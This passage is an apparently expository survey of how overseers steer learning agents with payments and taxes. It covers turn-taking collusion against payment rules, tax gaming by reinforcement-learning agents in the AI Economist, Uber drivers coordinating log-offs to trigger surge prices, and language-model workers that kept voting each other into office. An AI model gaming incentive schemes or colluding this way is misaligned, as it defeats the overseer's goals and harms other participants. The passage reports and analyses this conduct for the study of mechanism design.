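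The guarantee takes effect very slowly. The bound on the average payment is $8\sqrt{|Z|}\,(R(T)/T)^{1/4}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. With ten possible endings and regret of $\sqrt T$, the bound drops below 0.1 only after about $1.7\times10^{19}$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and far smaller promises than those in the theorem were enough in their experiments.

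### Mixed equilibria need advice

The payments described so far reward particular actions. In a mixed equilibrium, agents randomise, and an overseer that sees only their actions can't pay them for using the right probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that payments alone may then fail to steer agents to the chosen equilibrium. In their example, two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't. A third agent has no choice to make and loses 10 whenever the first two match. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the first two choose at random with equal probabilities.

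Learners can avoid the chosen equilibrium without ever having regret. In every round, they play an equilibrium of the game with payments, choosing one in which neither agent randomises if one exists. Without payments, they match. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the overseer would have to pay each of the two agents at least 2 in every round. It could instead try to remove every equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, but it would then have to promise one of the agents more than 2 for either kind of mismatch. In both cases, the payments don't shrink to zero.

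The overseer can solve this problem by randomising for the agents. It draws an action for each agent and recommends it privately, as Monderer and Tennenholtz had already proposed. Following the recommendation requires no randomising by the agent, so the overseer can reward it like any other target. They showed that an overseer can bring about any mixed equilibrium this way without paying anything once the agents comply. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which the recommendations to different agents can depend on one another, as when traffic lights show green to one road and red to the other. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to games with several moves.

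### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule for overseers that see only the path of play on four benchmark games: three-player Kuhn poker, a small version of Battleship, a game about a smuggler and a sheriff, and one in which two drivers compete for passengers. The overseer computed the best equilibrium beforehand, paid nothing for ten rounds and then started to steer. The agents moved to the best equilibrium in every game. Larger promises worked faster but led to larger payments. In most cases, a constant $P$ of 8 or less was enough to reach the exact equilibrium.

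Unlike in the theorem, the overseer in these tests kept $P$ constant and adjusted $\alpha$ according to how far the agents were from the target. All the agents also used the same learning algorithm, CFR+, so the results provide little evidence about the theorem's main advantage, that it applies whichever no-regret algorithm the agents use. Zhang and colleagues also tested two other algorithms in a small Stag Hunt. Without payments, one of these reached the good equilibrium from only one of four starting points, and payments redirected it there.

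### When the overseer doesn't know the target

An overseer may know what it values without knowing which equilibrium is best. Zhang and colleagues' method lets the overseer work out the best equilibrium while steering the agents. The method requires the overseer to know the agents' payoffs and, in games with several moves, to see their full strategies.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the second requirement for games with a single move. The overseer keeps adjusting its payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible. On average, the payments come to cancel the differences between the agent's own payoffs, so the overseer can infer those differences from the payments. Simply raising the payment for an action until the agent adopts it would be unreliable. A no-regret learner may respond late, because its regret depends on its whole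 history. If it has done better than every fixed action by a total of 100, it can play almost anything for the next 100 rounds without building up regret.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* also lets payments continue indefinitely if they are worth their cost. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, paying each agent 1 per round for cooperating costs 2 and raises welfare from 2 to 6, so an overseer that values welfare and money equally should keep paying. The paper defines the best value an overseer can achieve net of payments. It proves that an overseer that doesn't know the agents' payoffs in advance can come within order $T^{-1/4}$ of this value, and that even one that knows the game can't exceed it by more than order $T^{-1/2}$.

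*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives a method for games with several moves that needs neither the agents' payoffs nor their full strategies. It sets aside about $T^{3/4}$ rounds for learning the payoffs, or roughly 32,000 of the first million. In the remaining rounds, the overseer recommends actions, pays agents for following them, and gradually improves its recommendations. The table compares the rates when regret is of order $\sqrt T$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The bottom-right entry comes from Yorulmaz and Başar, and the others come from the original steering paper.

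| What the overseer sees | Target known in advance | Target worked out during play |
|---|---|---|
| Full strategies, or a game with one move | Distance and payments $T^{-1/4}$ | Distance and payments $T^{-1/6}$ |
| Only the path of play | Distance $T^{-1/4}$, payments $T^{-1/8}$ | Distance $T^{-1/4}$, payments $T^{-1/8}$ |

The newer method assumes more about the agents. The overseer labels each test of their payoffs as a separate situation, and the method assumes that the agents learn afresh and have no regret under each label. An agent that carried its experience over between tests could mislead the overseer. In simulations of a Stag Hunt, the agents started to follow the recommendations after a few updates, but the recommendations took longer to settle on the joint stag hunt.

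### Agents that take turns

Monderer and Tennenholtz warned that colluding agents might profit from payments the overseer promised but hoped never to make. With the payoffs in their example, if the two agents alternate between both choosing the fast provider and both choosing the slow one, agent 1 gets 13 in the fast rounds and 2 in the slow rounds, while agent 2 gets 3 and 12. Each averages 7.5, more than the 6 and 4 they would get by complying, and the overseer pays 10 in every round.

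The steering rule has the same weakness. The following example does not come from a published source. Two agents play a coordination game that pays each of them 0.4 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and the overseer wants both to choose A. If they comply, each earns $0.4+\alpha$ per round. Suppose they take turns choosing B instead. Their actions never match, so the game pays nothing, but the overseer gives $1+\alpha$ to whichever agent chose A. Each agent averages

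$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

which is more than $0.4+\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is below 0.2. With two agents and regret of $\sqrt T$, the theorem's own choice of $\alpha$ falls below 0.2 once $T$ exceeds 40,000.

Choosing A is still dominant in each round, so an agent loses $0.4+\alpha$ whenever it takes its turn to choose B. It accepts this loss because its partner will choose B in the next round. The agents can sustain this arrangement if each would respond to a missed turn by complying with the overseer from then on. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, taking one's turn is worthwhile if $0.6\gamma \ge 0.4+\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this requires $\gamma \ge 5/6$.

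These agents violate the theorem's assumption of no-regret learning because they are farsighted. If an agent had always chosen A and its partner's actions had stayed the same, it would have received $0.4+\alpha$ in the rounds when its partner chose A and $1+\alpha$ in the others, an average of $0.7+\alpha$. Its regret is therefore $0.2+\alpha/2$ per round, which never shrinks. The agent has no policy regret from taking turns rather than always choosing A, because its partner would have stopped taking turns if the agent had always chosen A.

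In this game, the overseer can remove the temptation to take turns by paying less. An agent whose partner chooses B gives up only 0.4 by choosing A, so 0.4 is enough compensation. Choosing A then earns $0.4+\alpha$ whatever the partner does, while choosing B earns 0 or 0.4, so A remains dominant. Taking turns now averages only $0.2+\alpha/2$. Under the general rule, the overseer pays 1, which is enough in every game with payoffs between 0 and 1. An overseer that knows the payoffs can calculate the smallest sufficient amount for each game. It can also calculate the agents' regret during play, and treat regret that keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds as a sign that they aren't the no-regret learners it assumed.

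Smaller compensation doesn't protect the overseer in every game. If both agents earned more by choosing B together than by choosing A together, farsighted agents could hold out for B even if the overseer offered no compensation. But the scaled Stag Hunt is safe from turn-taking even with compensation of 1. The agent that hunts stag would get $1+\alpha$ and the other 0.75, an average of $0.875+\alpha/2$, less than the $1+\alpha$ each gets by complying.

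No-regret agents may play on behalf of owners who care about their own long-term payoffs. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies this case when the owners can also have their agents pay one another for particular actions. An overseer of such agents would have to account for the owners' payments as well as its own.

### Agents that respond only to the present

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, question the no-regret assumption from the opposite direction. Keeping regret low usually requires taking the whole history into account, while people tend to rely heavily on recent experience. The paper therefore studies Markovian agents, whose next strategy depends only on their current strategies and the current rewards, including those from the overseer. The naive learners of the previous section fit this description.

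The overseer doesn't know how the agents update their strategies, but it has a finite list of possible update rules that includes the true one. It can simulate every rule on the list as often as it likes, but it gets only one run with the real agents and can't reset them. For example, it may not know whether the agents take large or small learning steps. It could offer a moderate bonus, see how far their strategies move, and set the next bonus accordingly. Huang and colleagues let each payment depend on everything the overseer has seen so far, and choose the payment plan that maximises

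$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E_f\bigl[\beta\cdot\text{(value of the final strategies)} - \text{(total payments)}\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the list of update rules, and $\beta$ is the weight the overseer gives the result relative to the cost. Huang and colleagues prove that no other plan can improve on the best plan's cost or result under one update rule without doing worse on cost or result under another. They also prove that if some plan brings the agents close enough to the target under every rule, the best plan does too when $\beta$ is large enough. For short lists, they compute the plan by tracking how likely each rule is. For long lists, the overseer first explores to identify the rule and then steers the agents.

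Huang and colleagues judge success by the agents' strategies at the end of a fixed-length run, and the target doesn't have to be an equilibrium. If it isn't, the agents may leave it once the payments stop. The definition of Markovian agents also covers the pair that takes turns, because their next actions are their current ones swapped. An overseer could recognise such a pair and stop compensating it, but only if this behaviour was already on its list.

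### Large populations

With thousands of agents, the overseer can't keep track of every combination of strategies. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses mean-field games, in which the agents are interchangeable and each one's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions. For instance, a driver cares how crowded a road is, but not who else is on it. The overseer initially knows neither the agents' own rewards nor how their actions move them between states. In each round, it observes the population's distribution and follows one randomly chosen agent, whose rewards it sees with noise.

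The overseer must get the agents to try unfamiliar behaviour so that it can learn about the game, and then move them to the outcome it prefers. Ordinary no-regret learners might not respond as needed, because an agent that did very well in the first half of the game can do badly in the second half and still have no regret overall. Widmer and colleagues therefore assume that the agents have low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. This condition is stronger, but simple methods such as online gradient descent meet it.

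Under this assumption, the population's average shortfall from the best outcome shrinks to zero. If the agents have no rewards of their own, the average payment does too. Otherwise it may not, because holding the population at the target requires payments that cancel the differences in the agents' own rewards. Widmer and colleagues prove that the average payment beyond this cost shrinks to zero. The agents may coordinate their strategies as long as each keeps its regret low. This condition rules out a pair of agents that keeps taking turns to collect compensation.

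## Simulated taxpayers who learned to shift their income

Steering methods have guarantees because the overseer knows or can learn the game and the agents' regret is limited. In a simulated economy with movement, trade and taxes, an overseer may have to learn by trial and error, without guarantees, while the agents learn the same way. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an overseer this way to set income taxes. Their first report (2020) had described optimal taxation as a form of reward shaping, since taxes change what an agent gets for the same work. Their final article (2022) gives the fullest account of how the agents responded. Some learned to lower their tax bills by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

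### Ten tax years in a small economy

The economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which 4 or 10 agents collect wood and stone, trade them in an auction and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and pays between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the agent's building skill. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. Every action costs labour, and an agent with $C$ coins and accumulated labour $L$ has the utility

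$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta = 0.23.$$

Extra coins matter less to an agent that already has many. A house that pays 10 coins adds about 3.4 to the utility of an agent with 100 coins, and about 2.0 to that of an agent with 1,000. The labour of building it subtracts 2.1, so only the poorer agent gains by building it. Taxes also weaken the incentive to work, by making each house worth less to its builder.

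At the start of each year, the overseer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The agents can see the rates, which are the same for everyone. At the end of the year, the overseer collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents, so it can only redistribute income. It sees each agent's coins and materials, the market prices and last year's incomes, but not the agents' skills.

Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives for the overseer. One was the average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on agents with low incomes. The other was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 if all agents have the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. This objective is 400 if four agents have 100 coins each, and 0 if one of them has all 400.

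### Training the overseer and the agents together

The overseer and the agents learned during the same training run, using the same standard reinforcement learning method. Unlike the overseer designed by Baumann and colleagues, this one didn't predict the agents' next learning step. It also didn't hold its rule fixed while the agents learned, unlike the overseer in the nested training of Balaguer and colleagues.

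Such training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that if both sides learn at similar speeds, the overseer's rule will always suit the agents' past behaviour better than their present behaviour. Training is most fragile early on, when an untrained agent wanders around, is penalised for its labour and earns little. If the overseer is also trying random tax rates, some close to 100%, the agent may learn that doing nothing is best. The overseer then sees low incomes under every schedule and can't tell good rates from bad ones.

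Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the difficulties. The agents first learned without taxes, while the penalty for working gradually rose to its full level. Taxes came next, with a cap on rates that rose from 10% to 100%. An extra term in the overseer's objective initially rewarded it for choosing rates at random, so the agents encountered many schedules before the overseer began to optimise at roughly 30 million steps. Training with taxes lasted a billion steps. If the researchers removed the randomness too quickly, the overseer failed to improve, in part because the agents' poor play distorted its feedback. Even with these precautions, welfare swung up and down early in training.

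Because the taxpayers had practiced with random rates, the overseer probably also got feedback faster than in the matrix games of Baumann and colleagues. Taxpayers that can see the current rates and have already learned to respond to many schedules can react to a new one within the same year, without further learning.

An overseer can badly misjudge its incentives before the agents have adapted to them. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a training run in the same kind of economy, with an overseer that calculates how its taxes affect the agents' learning. The agents had first learned to work without taxes. After 1,300 episodes, high taxes on the skilled agents had made incomes almost equal, and welfare reached an early peak because those agents were still working hard. The skilled agents then worked less, and productivity fell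 to its lowest point near episode 8,900. It recovered only after the overseer changed its rates.

### Gains over the Saez tax

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes mainly with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best marginal tax rate at income $z$ in a simplified economy:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the relative weight that the overseer's objective gives to people who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ depends on how incomes are distributed around and above $z$. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when the share that earners keep rises by 1%. The best rate is lower when people respond more strongly to taxes. With $G = 0.4$ and $a = 2$, it is 37.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 23% if the elasticity is 1.

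The Saez formula assumes that each person makes a single decision about how much to work. In a 100-agent economy where this holds, the overseer learned nearly the same rates as the formula gives. In the four-agent version of Gather-Trade-Build, weighted utility was over 8% higher under the overseer's tax than under the Saez tax, and equality times productivity was over 12% higher. With ten agents in the same layout, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

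These comparisons were fairly strict, because Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that made the Saez tax perform best. A standard regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the best value was about 3. They attribute much of the difference to trade, which the Saez formula leaves out. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their own incomes never reached that bracket. In the 2020 report, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity, but part of that lead may have come from the weaker comparison, since the Saez tax there used an elasticity estimated by regression.

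In the four-agent economy, the learned tax rates were highest for income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. This created an opportunity for agents that could choose when to earn.

### Why uneven income can be cheaper

Suppose an agent will earn 200 coins over two years, and the tax each year is 50% on the first 100 coins and nothing above that. The agent pays 100 coins in total if it earns 100 each year, but only 50 if it earns all 200 in the second year. The table compares this schedule with the 2018 US federal rates, using the simulation's scale of one coin per $1,000.

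| Income in the two years | Total tax, falling rates | Total tax, 2018 US rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 36.3 |
| 0 and 200 | 50 | 45.3 |

More generally, let $T(z)$ be the tax on a year's income of $z$. If an agent that earns $z$ in both years moves $d$ coins from one year to the other, its total tax changes by

$$T(z+d)+T(z-d)-2T(z).$$

Moving income from a bad year to a good year lowers an agent's total tax if the coins added in the good year face lower rates than the coins removed from the bad year. This can't happen under rising marginal rates, as in the US schedule, so a steady income is taxed least. The overseer's learned schedule had marginal rates that rose over some income ranges and fell over others. An agent that earned about 160 coins a year could lower its tax by alternating between higher and lower incomes, paying the low rate on coins above 160 in good years and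 avoiding the high rate on some of the coins below 160 in bad years.

The rules of Gather-Trade-Build make it easy to shift income between years. Income is the change in an agent's coins over the year, so an agent can reduce it by buying materials and then build with them the next year. Uneven income does the agent little harm, because its utility depends on the coins it has accumulated and not on what it can spend each year. The other agents lose, because everyone shares the tax revenue equally. In an economy with four agents, if one cuts its tax by 50 coins, each agent's share of the revenue falls by 12.5, so that agent gains only 37.5 and the other three lose 12.5 each.

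Zheng and colleagues found that high earners alternated between high and low incomes under both the Saez tax and the learned taxes, whose rates fell over part of the income range. They did not find this under the progressive US schedule. They call the behaviour tax gaming and distinguish it from tax evasion, because the agents had no way to hide income. Under the learned taxes, more gaming meant less revenue, but revenue was still higher than under any of the other schedules. The reported welfare gains include this loss. The overseer had trained with agents that shifted their income, so it could account for the shifting. In the two-year example, an overseer that assumed steady incomes would expect 100 coins in tax but receive 50.

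### A known rule and a changing rule

An agent that shifts its income exploits the structure of a tax schedule it already knows, and it would save just as much tax if the rates never changed again. A farsighted agent can also try to change the rates. For instance, it can work less whenever taxes are high, so that an overseer using the Saez formula estimates a higher elasticity and lowers the rates.

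The overseer needs different remedies for the two kinds of behaviour. It can stop income shifting by setting rates that rise with income, or by taxing each agent on its average income over several years. In the two-year example, averaging makes the total tax 100 however the agent divides its income. But agents would still have a reason to work less to bring down future rates.

The simulated taxpayers in Zheng and colleagues' study may have shifted their income both to reduce their tax and to influence later rates. The overseer set each year's rates after observing the previous year's incomes, and the agents maximised their utility over all ten years, so an agent could have gained by influencing later rates. The researchers measured gaming by comparing the tax an agent owed with what it would have owed on the same total income spread evenly across the years. This comparison can't detect any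 effect of the agent's income on later rates.

### Tests on newcomers

The gains over the Saez tax come from agents that had trained alongside the overseer. Runs with different random seeds produced similar tax schedules, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one group of agents. It is harder for a schedule to work on agents that weren't part of its training.

In the 2020 report, groups of four people played five-minute episodes for real money under a fixed tax schedule that the overseer had learned earlier. The researchers removed trading because it was too awkward for the players, and they divided the income thresholds by three because people were less productive than the trained agents. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and it produced higher weighted welfare than the Saez tax, the US schedule or no tax. The players also tried things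 that the simulated agents had not, such as blocking one another's way to the materials. However, the test is weak evidence about whether people would game the schedule, because a group normally played only one episode under each schedule and had little time to discover income shifting.

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* reimplemented the AI Economist's training method with less success, using a smaller map, tax years of ten steps and four training runs. With taxes phased in, the method reached high welfare for a while but ended no better than the US schedule. The paper suggests that introducing the overseer partway through may have done more harm than good, especially since the phasing-in is hard to tune. The paper's own method ended with higher welfare than the US schedule in three of the four runs, but welfare suddenly dropped in the other.

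In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls the original result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of the taxes depends on how one measures welfare and which responses the simulation allows.

### Later tax simulations

Tax avoidance appeared again in TaxAI, a simulation that Mi and colleagues published in 2024 and calibrated to US data. Rawat reports that its households learned to avoid taxes without being programmed to. In 2025, Mi and colleagues trained an overseer in this simulation with 1,000 households. Output per head was about four times as high as under the Saez tax and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US schedule. The differences are probably that large because the two comparison schedules suited the simulated economy poorly. Mi and colleagues also tracked exploitability, the amount an agent could gain by switching to its best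 response while all the others kept their strategies. It fell throughout training, which is some evidence that a newly trained household would have found little left to exploit.

In *LLM Economist*, a language model sets the taxes and up to 100 others play the workers. Their parameters stay fixed during the simulation, and they adapt by reading records of earlier results. The overseer had to give the workers time to adapt. It reached 62% of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with 128 steps. Longer years brought no further gain because the workers had stopped adjusting after about 120 steps.

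The final schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US rates. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by searching around the overseer's solution, raised it by 114%, so this comparison doesn't support the abstract's claim of an improvement over Saez taxes. The researchers tested each schedule by letting workers adapt to it for a single tax year, so the gain over the US rates didn't depend on workers already being used to the new schedule. But with only one year, workers couldn't shift income from one year to another. In another version, workers elected the overseer. Two of the three workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

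Other recent work focuses on equality and productivity. *TaxAgent* (2025), also based on a language model, made incomes more equal without much loss of productivity. Zhang and colleagues built an overseer that infers the agents' hidden skills from their behaviour, and tested it in the AI Economist's simulation on four agents that kept learning. It achieved much higher equality than an overseer trained by standard reinforcement learning, with about the same productivity.

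Tacchetti and colleagues recommend nested training like that of Balaguer and colleagues, which keeps the rule from depending on one group's habits. But they warn that it doesn't guarantee protection against strategic participants. Someone could train an agent to disrupt a finished rule, and people who know an overseer will learn from their behaviour may try to sway the rule before it is finished.

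## Ride-hailing prices and the question of who adapts faster

Unlike the simulated taxpayers, who shifted their income under rates that stayed fixed for a year, some Uber drivers have exploited a price that changes within minutes. Uber raises fares when an area has too few drivers for its passengers, and the higher fare is supposed to attract more drivers. Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, describe how drivers resisted and gamed the company's algorithms. Some logged off together so that the algorithm would register a shortage, then logged back on once the fare had risen.

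According to a University of Warwick statement about the study, the researchers interviewed drivers in New York and London and read 1,012 posts on an online forum. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week. The posts show that drivers tried to organise switch-offs, but not how many took part or how far fares rose.

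A second case comes from Reagan National Airport near Washington. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes a driver saying that they all turned off their apps five minutes before a plane landed. Lyft responded that it could remove drivers who tampered with its prices.

### When logging off pays

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analysed the drivers' incentives with a game between two drivers. On average there are $D$ customers, where $D$ is between 1 and 2. If the normal fare is 1 and $S$ drivers are online, the fare is

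$$p = 1 + F\,\frac{D-S}{D}$$

when $S$ is less than $D$, and 1 otherwise. $F$ is the highest possible surge fee. A driver who has logged off can log back on and accept a customer at the higher fare before the algorithm lowers it. But if the other driver stayed online, that driver takes the first customer, and only the remaining demand of $D-1$ is left.

The table gives a driver's expected earnings for three combinations of demand and surge fee, calculated from these formulas.

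| Demand and highest fee | Both online | Online while the other is off | Off while the other is online | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D=1.2$, $F=0.5$ | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| $D=1.2$, $F=1$ | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| $D=1.8$, $F=1$ | 0.90 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.80 |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which logging off counts as cooperating, so both drivers stay online. The second row is a Stag Hunt, so a driver who trusts the other to log off should do the same. Forum messages could create that trust. In the third row, logging off is better whatever the other driver does.

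All this assumes that customers accept any fare. If higher fares drive customers away, logging off becomes riskier, but a cap on the surge fee can make it profitable. Suppose demand is 2 at the normal fare and falls by 0.6 each time the fare rises by 1. With a highest fee of 3, a driver who logs off alone raises the fare to 2.5, which cuts demand to 1.1. This driver can expect to earn only 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, compared with 1 for staying online. If a regulator lowers the highest fee to 0.5, the fare rises only to 1.25 and demand stays at 1.85. The driver can now expect 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06, so logging off pays. Schröder and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a cap and suggest better public transport, which makes it easier for passengers to refuse a high fare, and shared rides, which reduce the number of cars needed.

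### Price records from 59 urban areas

To find out whether this happens elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes over four weeks in 2019. At Reagan, fares rose and fell repeatedly in the evening, apparently unrelated to the number of seats on arriving planes. The surges continued even though Uber had already capped the fee there in response to the reports. Using only the speed and size of price changes, Schröder and colleagues found a similar pattern on six other routes: two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai.

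For Reagan, the drivers' account and the price records support each other. The evidence for the other routes is weaker. Schröder and colleagues couldn't see how many drivers were online, and they acknowledge that confirming a switch-off may require that data. An algorithm that overreacts to ordinary fluctuations might also produce short, frequent surges. Their simulation of 160 drivers reproduced the evening pattern with constant demand, but they had programmed the drivers to maximise the group's profit. The simulation therefore shows how cooperation would affect prices but doesn't establish that drivers would manage to cooperate.

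Later theoretical work, which *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews, found that logging off at low prices and returning after the surge can be a Nash equilibrium. Prices then rise and fall in cycles, which a minimum price can eliminate. The paper itself studied what happens when drivers know the platform's rules, because an EU directive that member states must adopt by December 2026 requires platforms to explain such rules in plain language. It simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each a language model told to maximise its own income. The platform offered to pay idle drivers to move to other areas.

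Drivers declined about 80% of these offers when they didn't know the rules, but only 25% when they did. Their knowledge of the rules reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% if it sent drivers to where it had just lost customers, but didn't affect profit if it followed a demand forecast. However, these drivers had no memory, so they couldn't have learned to collude over time.

### The slower side leads

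Drivers who log off together make the first move, and the pricing algorithm responds. Zrnic and colleagues use this case to motivate a general result about an overseer with rule $\theta$ and a group of agents with joint behaviour $\mu$, where both sides learn. The slower side updates once per epoch, and the faster side then updates $\tau$ times. If $\tau$ is large, the faster side has nearly reached its best response by the time the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore leads, as the spammers did when the filter was retrained frequently.

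Suppose first that the overseer adapts more slowly than the agents. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the agents are no-regret learners within each epoch. The overseer tries small random changes to its rule and moves away from those that increase its loss, which it can do without knowing what the agents want. The proof requires that the overseer's loss, measured after the agents have responded, is a convex function of the rule, so that every local minimum is also a global one. The losses must also be bounded and change smoothly. Over $T$ epochs, the overseer's average loss then comes within order $T^{-1/4}$ of what the best rule would achieve.

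In general, this guarantee holds only in the limit of very long epochs. If the agents use gradient descent on a sufficiently curved loss, a fixed epoch length is enough, because the agents start each epoch where they ended the last one. If something reset their behaviour at the start of every epoch, the errors would keep adding up.

If the overseer is faster, the theorem requires it to converge to its best response within each epoch. The agents' updates must depend continuously on what has happened so far, and the agents must satisfy

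$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\bigl(\mu_t,\theta(\mu_t)\bigr) - \min_\mu R\bigl(\mu,\theta(\mu)\bigr) \to 0,$$

where $R$ is the agents' loss and $\theta(\mu)$ is the rule the overseer adopts in response to $\mu$. The average losses of both sides then approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents lead.

This condition is closer to policy regret than to ordinary regret, because it includes the overseer's reaction. Agents that meet only the ordinary no-regret condition don't necessarily become leaders. Both theorems treat the agents as a single player and assume that each side always has exactly one best response.

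### A fast overseer with a perfect score

The following example does not come from a published source. Drivers acting together choose a supply $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and the overseer sets a price $\theta$. The drivers earn $\theta\mu - \mu^2/2$, where the second term is their cost. The overseer wants the price to reflect scarcity, so it tries to make $\theta$ equal to $1-\mu$ and counts any difference as its error.

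If the overseer is slow, the drivers face a price that stays put, and their best supply is $\mu = \theta$. The overseer therefore chooses $\theta = 1/2$, the only price that equals $1-\mu$ once the drivers have responded. If the overseer is fast, the price becomes $1-\mu$ soon after the drivers choose their supply. They then earn

$$(1-\mu)\mu - \frac{\mu^2}{2} = \mu - \frac{3\mu^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $\mu = 1/3$.

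| | Slow overseer | Fast overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Price | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Drivers' earnings | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Overseer's error | 0 | 0 |

With the fast overseer, supply is a third lower, and the price and the drivers' earnings are a third higher. The overseer's error is zero in both cases, so this metric does not reveal the loss of supply. The overseer would have to track supply separately, or compare periods in which it updated the price at different speeds, to notice the loss.

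A fast overseer doesn't by itself make the drivers leaders. Naive learners would keep moving their supply toward $\mu = \theta$. Since the price keeps returning to $1-\mu$, they would settle at 1/2, as under a slow overseer. Drivers can do better without understanding the algorithm if they compare what they earn at different supplies after the price has adjusted. For example, if they try a supply of 1/2 for one week and 1/3 for another, they earn 0.125 and 0.167 per period, respectively.

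The drivers also need to act together. Suppose $n$ identical drivers choose their supply separately, each taking into account how the price will respond, and their combined cost is still $\mu^2/2$ when they share the work equally. Total supply is then $n/(2n+1)$, which is 0.4 for two drivers and about 0.48 for ten. A driver who holds back supply bears all of the lost business but shares the benefit of the higher price with the other drivers. With many drivers, a price that adjusts quickly therefore does little harm unless they coordinate.

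### When both sides prefer the agents to lead

Losing the lead doesn't always hurt an overseer. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the other side's move before choosing. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, in two common prediction problems, both sides can benefit when the agents lead.

The first is linear regression. The overseer predicts an outcome from the agents' features, and the agents, who want high predictions, can shift their features by any amount up to $B$. Suppose there is a single feature with a variance of 1, and a weight of 1 predicts the outcome perfectly when the agents don't manipulate the feature. If the overseer leads and $B = 2$, it anticipates that the agents will shift their feature by the full 2, so it lowers the weight to 1/5. The shift then raises the agents' predictions by 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The overseer's loss, half the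 average squared error, is also 0.4.

If the agents lead, they know that a larger shift will lower the weight. They do best with a shift of 1, and the overseer responds with a weight of 1/2. Their predictions rise by 0.5, and the overseer's loss falls to 0.25. When $B$ is 1 or less, the agents shift by the full amount in either case, so the order makes no difference. The example depends on the model having no constant term, because a constant term could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone.

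The second problem is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an agent belongs to a positive class, such as borrowers who will repay a loan. Only agents in the negative class manipulate their features, so a constant term couldn't cancel the shift. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, for any original data, neither side does worse when the agents lead, and that in some cases both do strictly better.

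They illustrated this with simulations of 100 data points over 50,000 epochs, in which the faster side made 200 updates per epoch. With $B = 2$ and 10% or 50% of the data positive, both sides had clearly lower losses when the agents led. The two equilibria coincided when 90% of the data were positive or when $B = 1$. In a second set of simulations, the agents could shift their features by any amount but incurred a penalty that grew with the square of the shift. Both sides again did better with the agents leading when this penalty was low, but the advantage vanished when the penalty was high and 90% of the data were positive.

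These results compare only the losses of the overseer and the agents. In the pricing example, drivers gain from leading and the overseer's error stays at zero, but passengers pay more and fewer of them get a ride.

### Charges that change more slowly than behaviour

An overseer that wants to keep the lead can adjust its incentives slowly while the agents learn quickly. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, analyse such a two-timescale design. Agent $i$ chooses an action $x_i$, such as how much electricity to use. It bears its own cost $\ell_i(x)$, which can depend on everyone's actions, and pays a charge $p_i x_i$, which is a subsidy if $p_i$ is negative. The overseer wants to minimise a social cost $\Phi(x)$. At step $k$, it moves each charge a fraction $\beta_k$ of the way toward the agent's externality:

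$$p_{i,k+1} = (1-\beta_k)\,p_{i,k} + \beta_k\left(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

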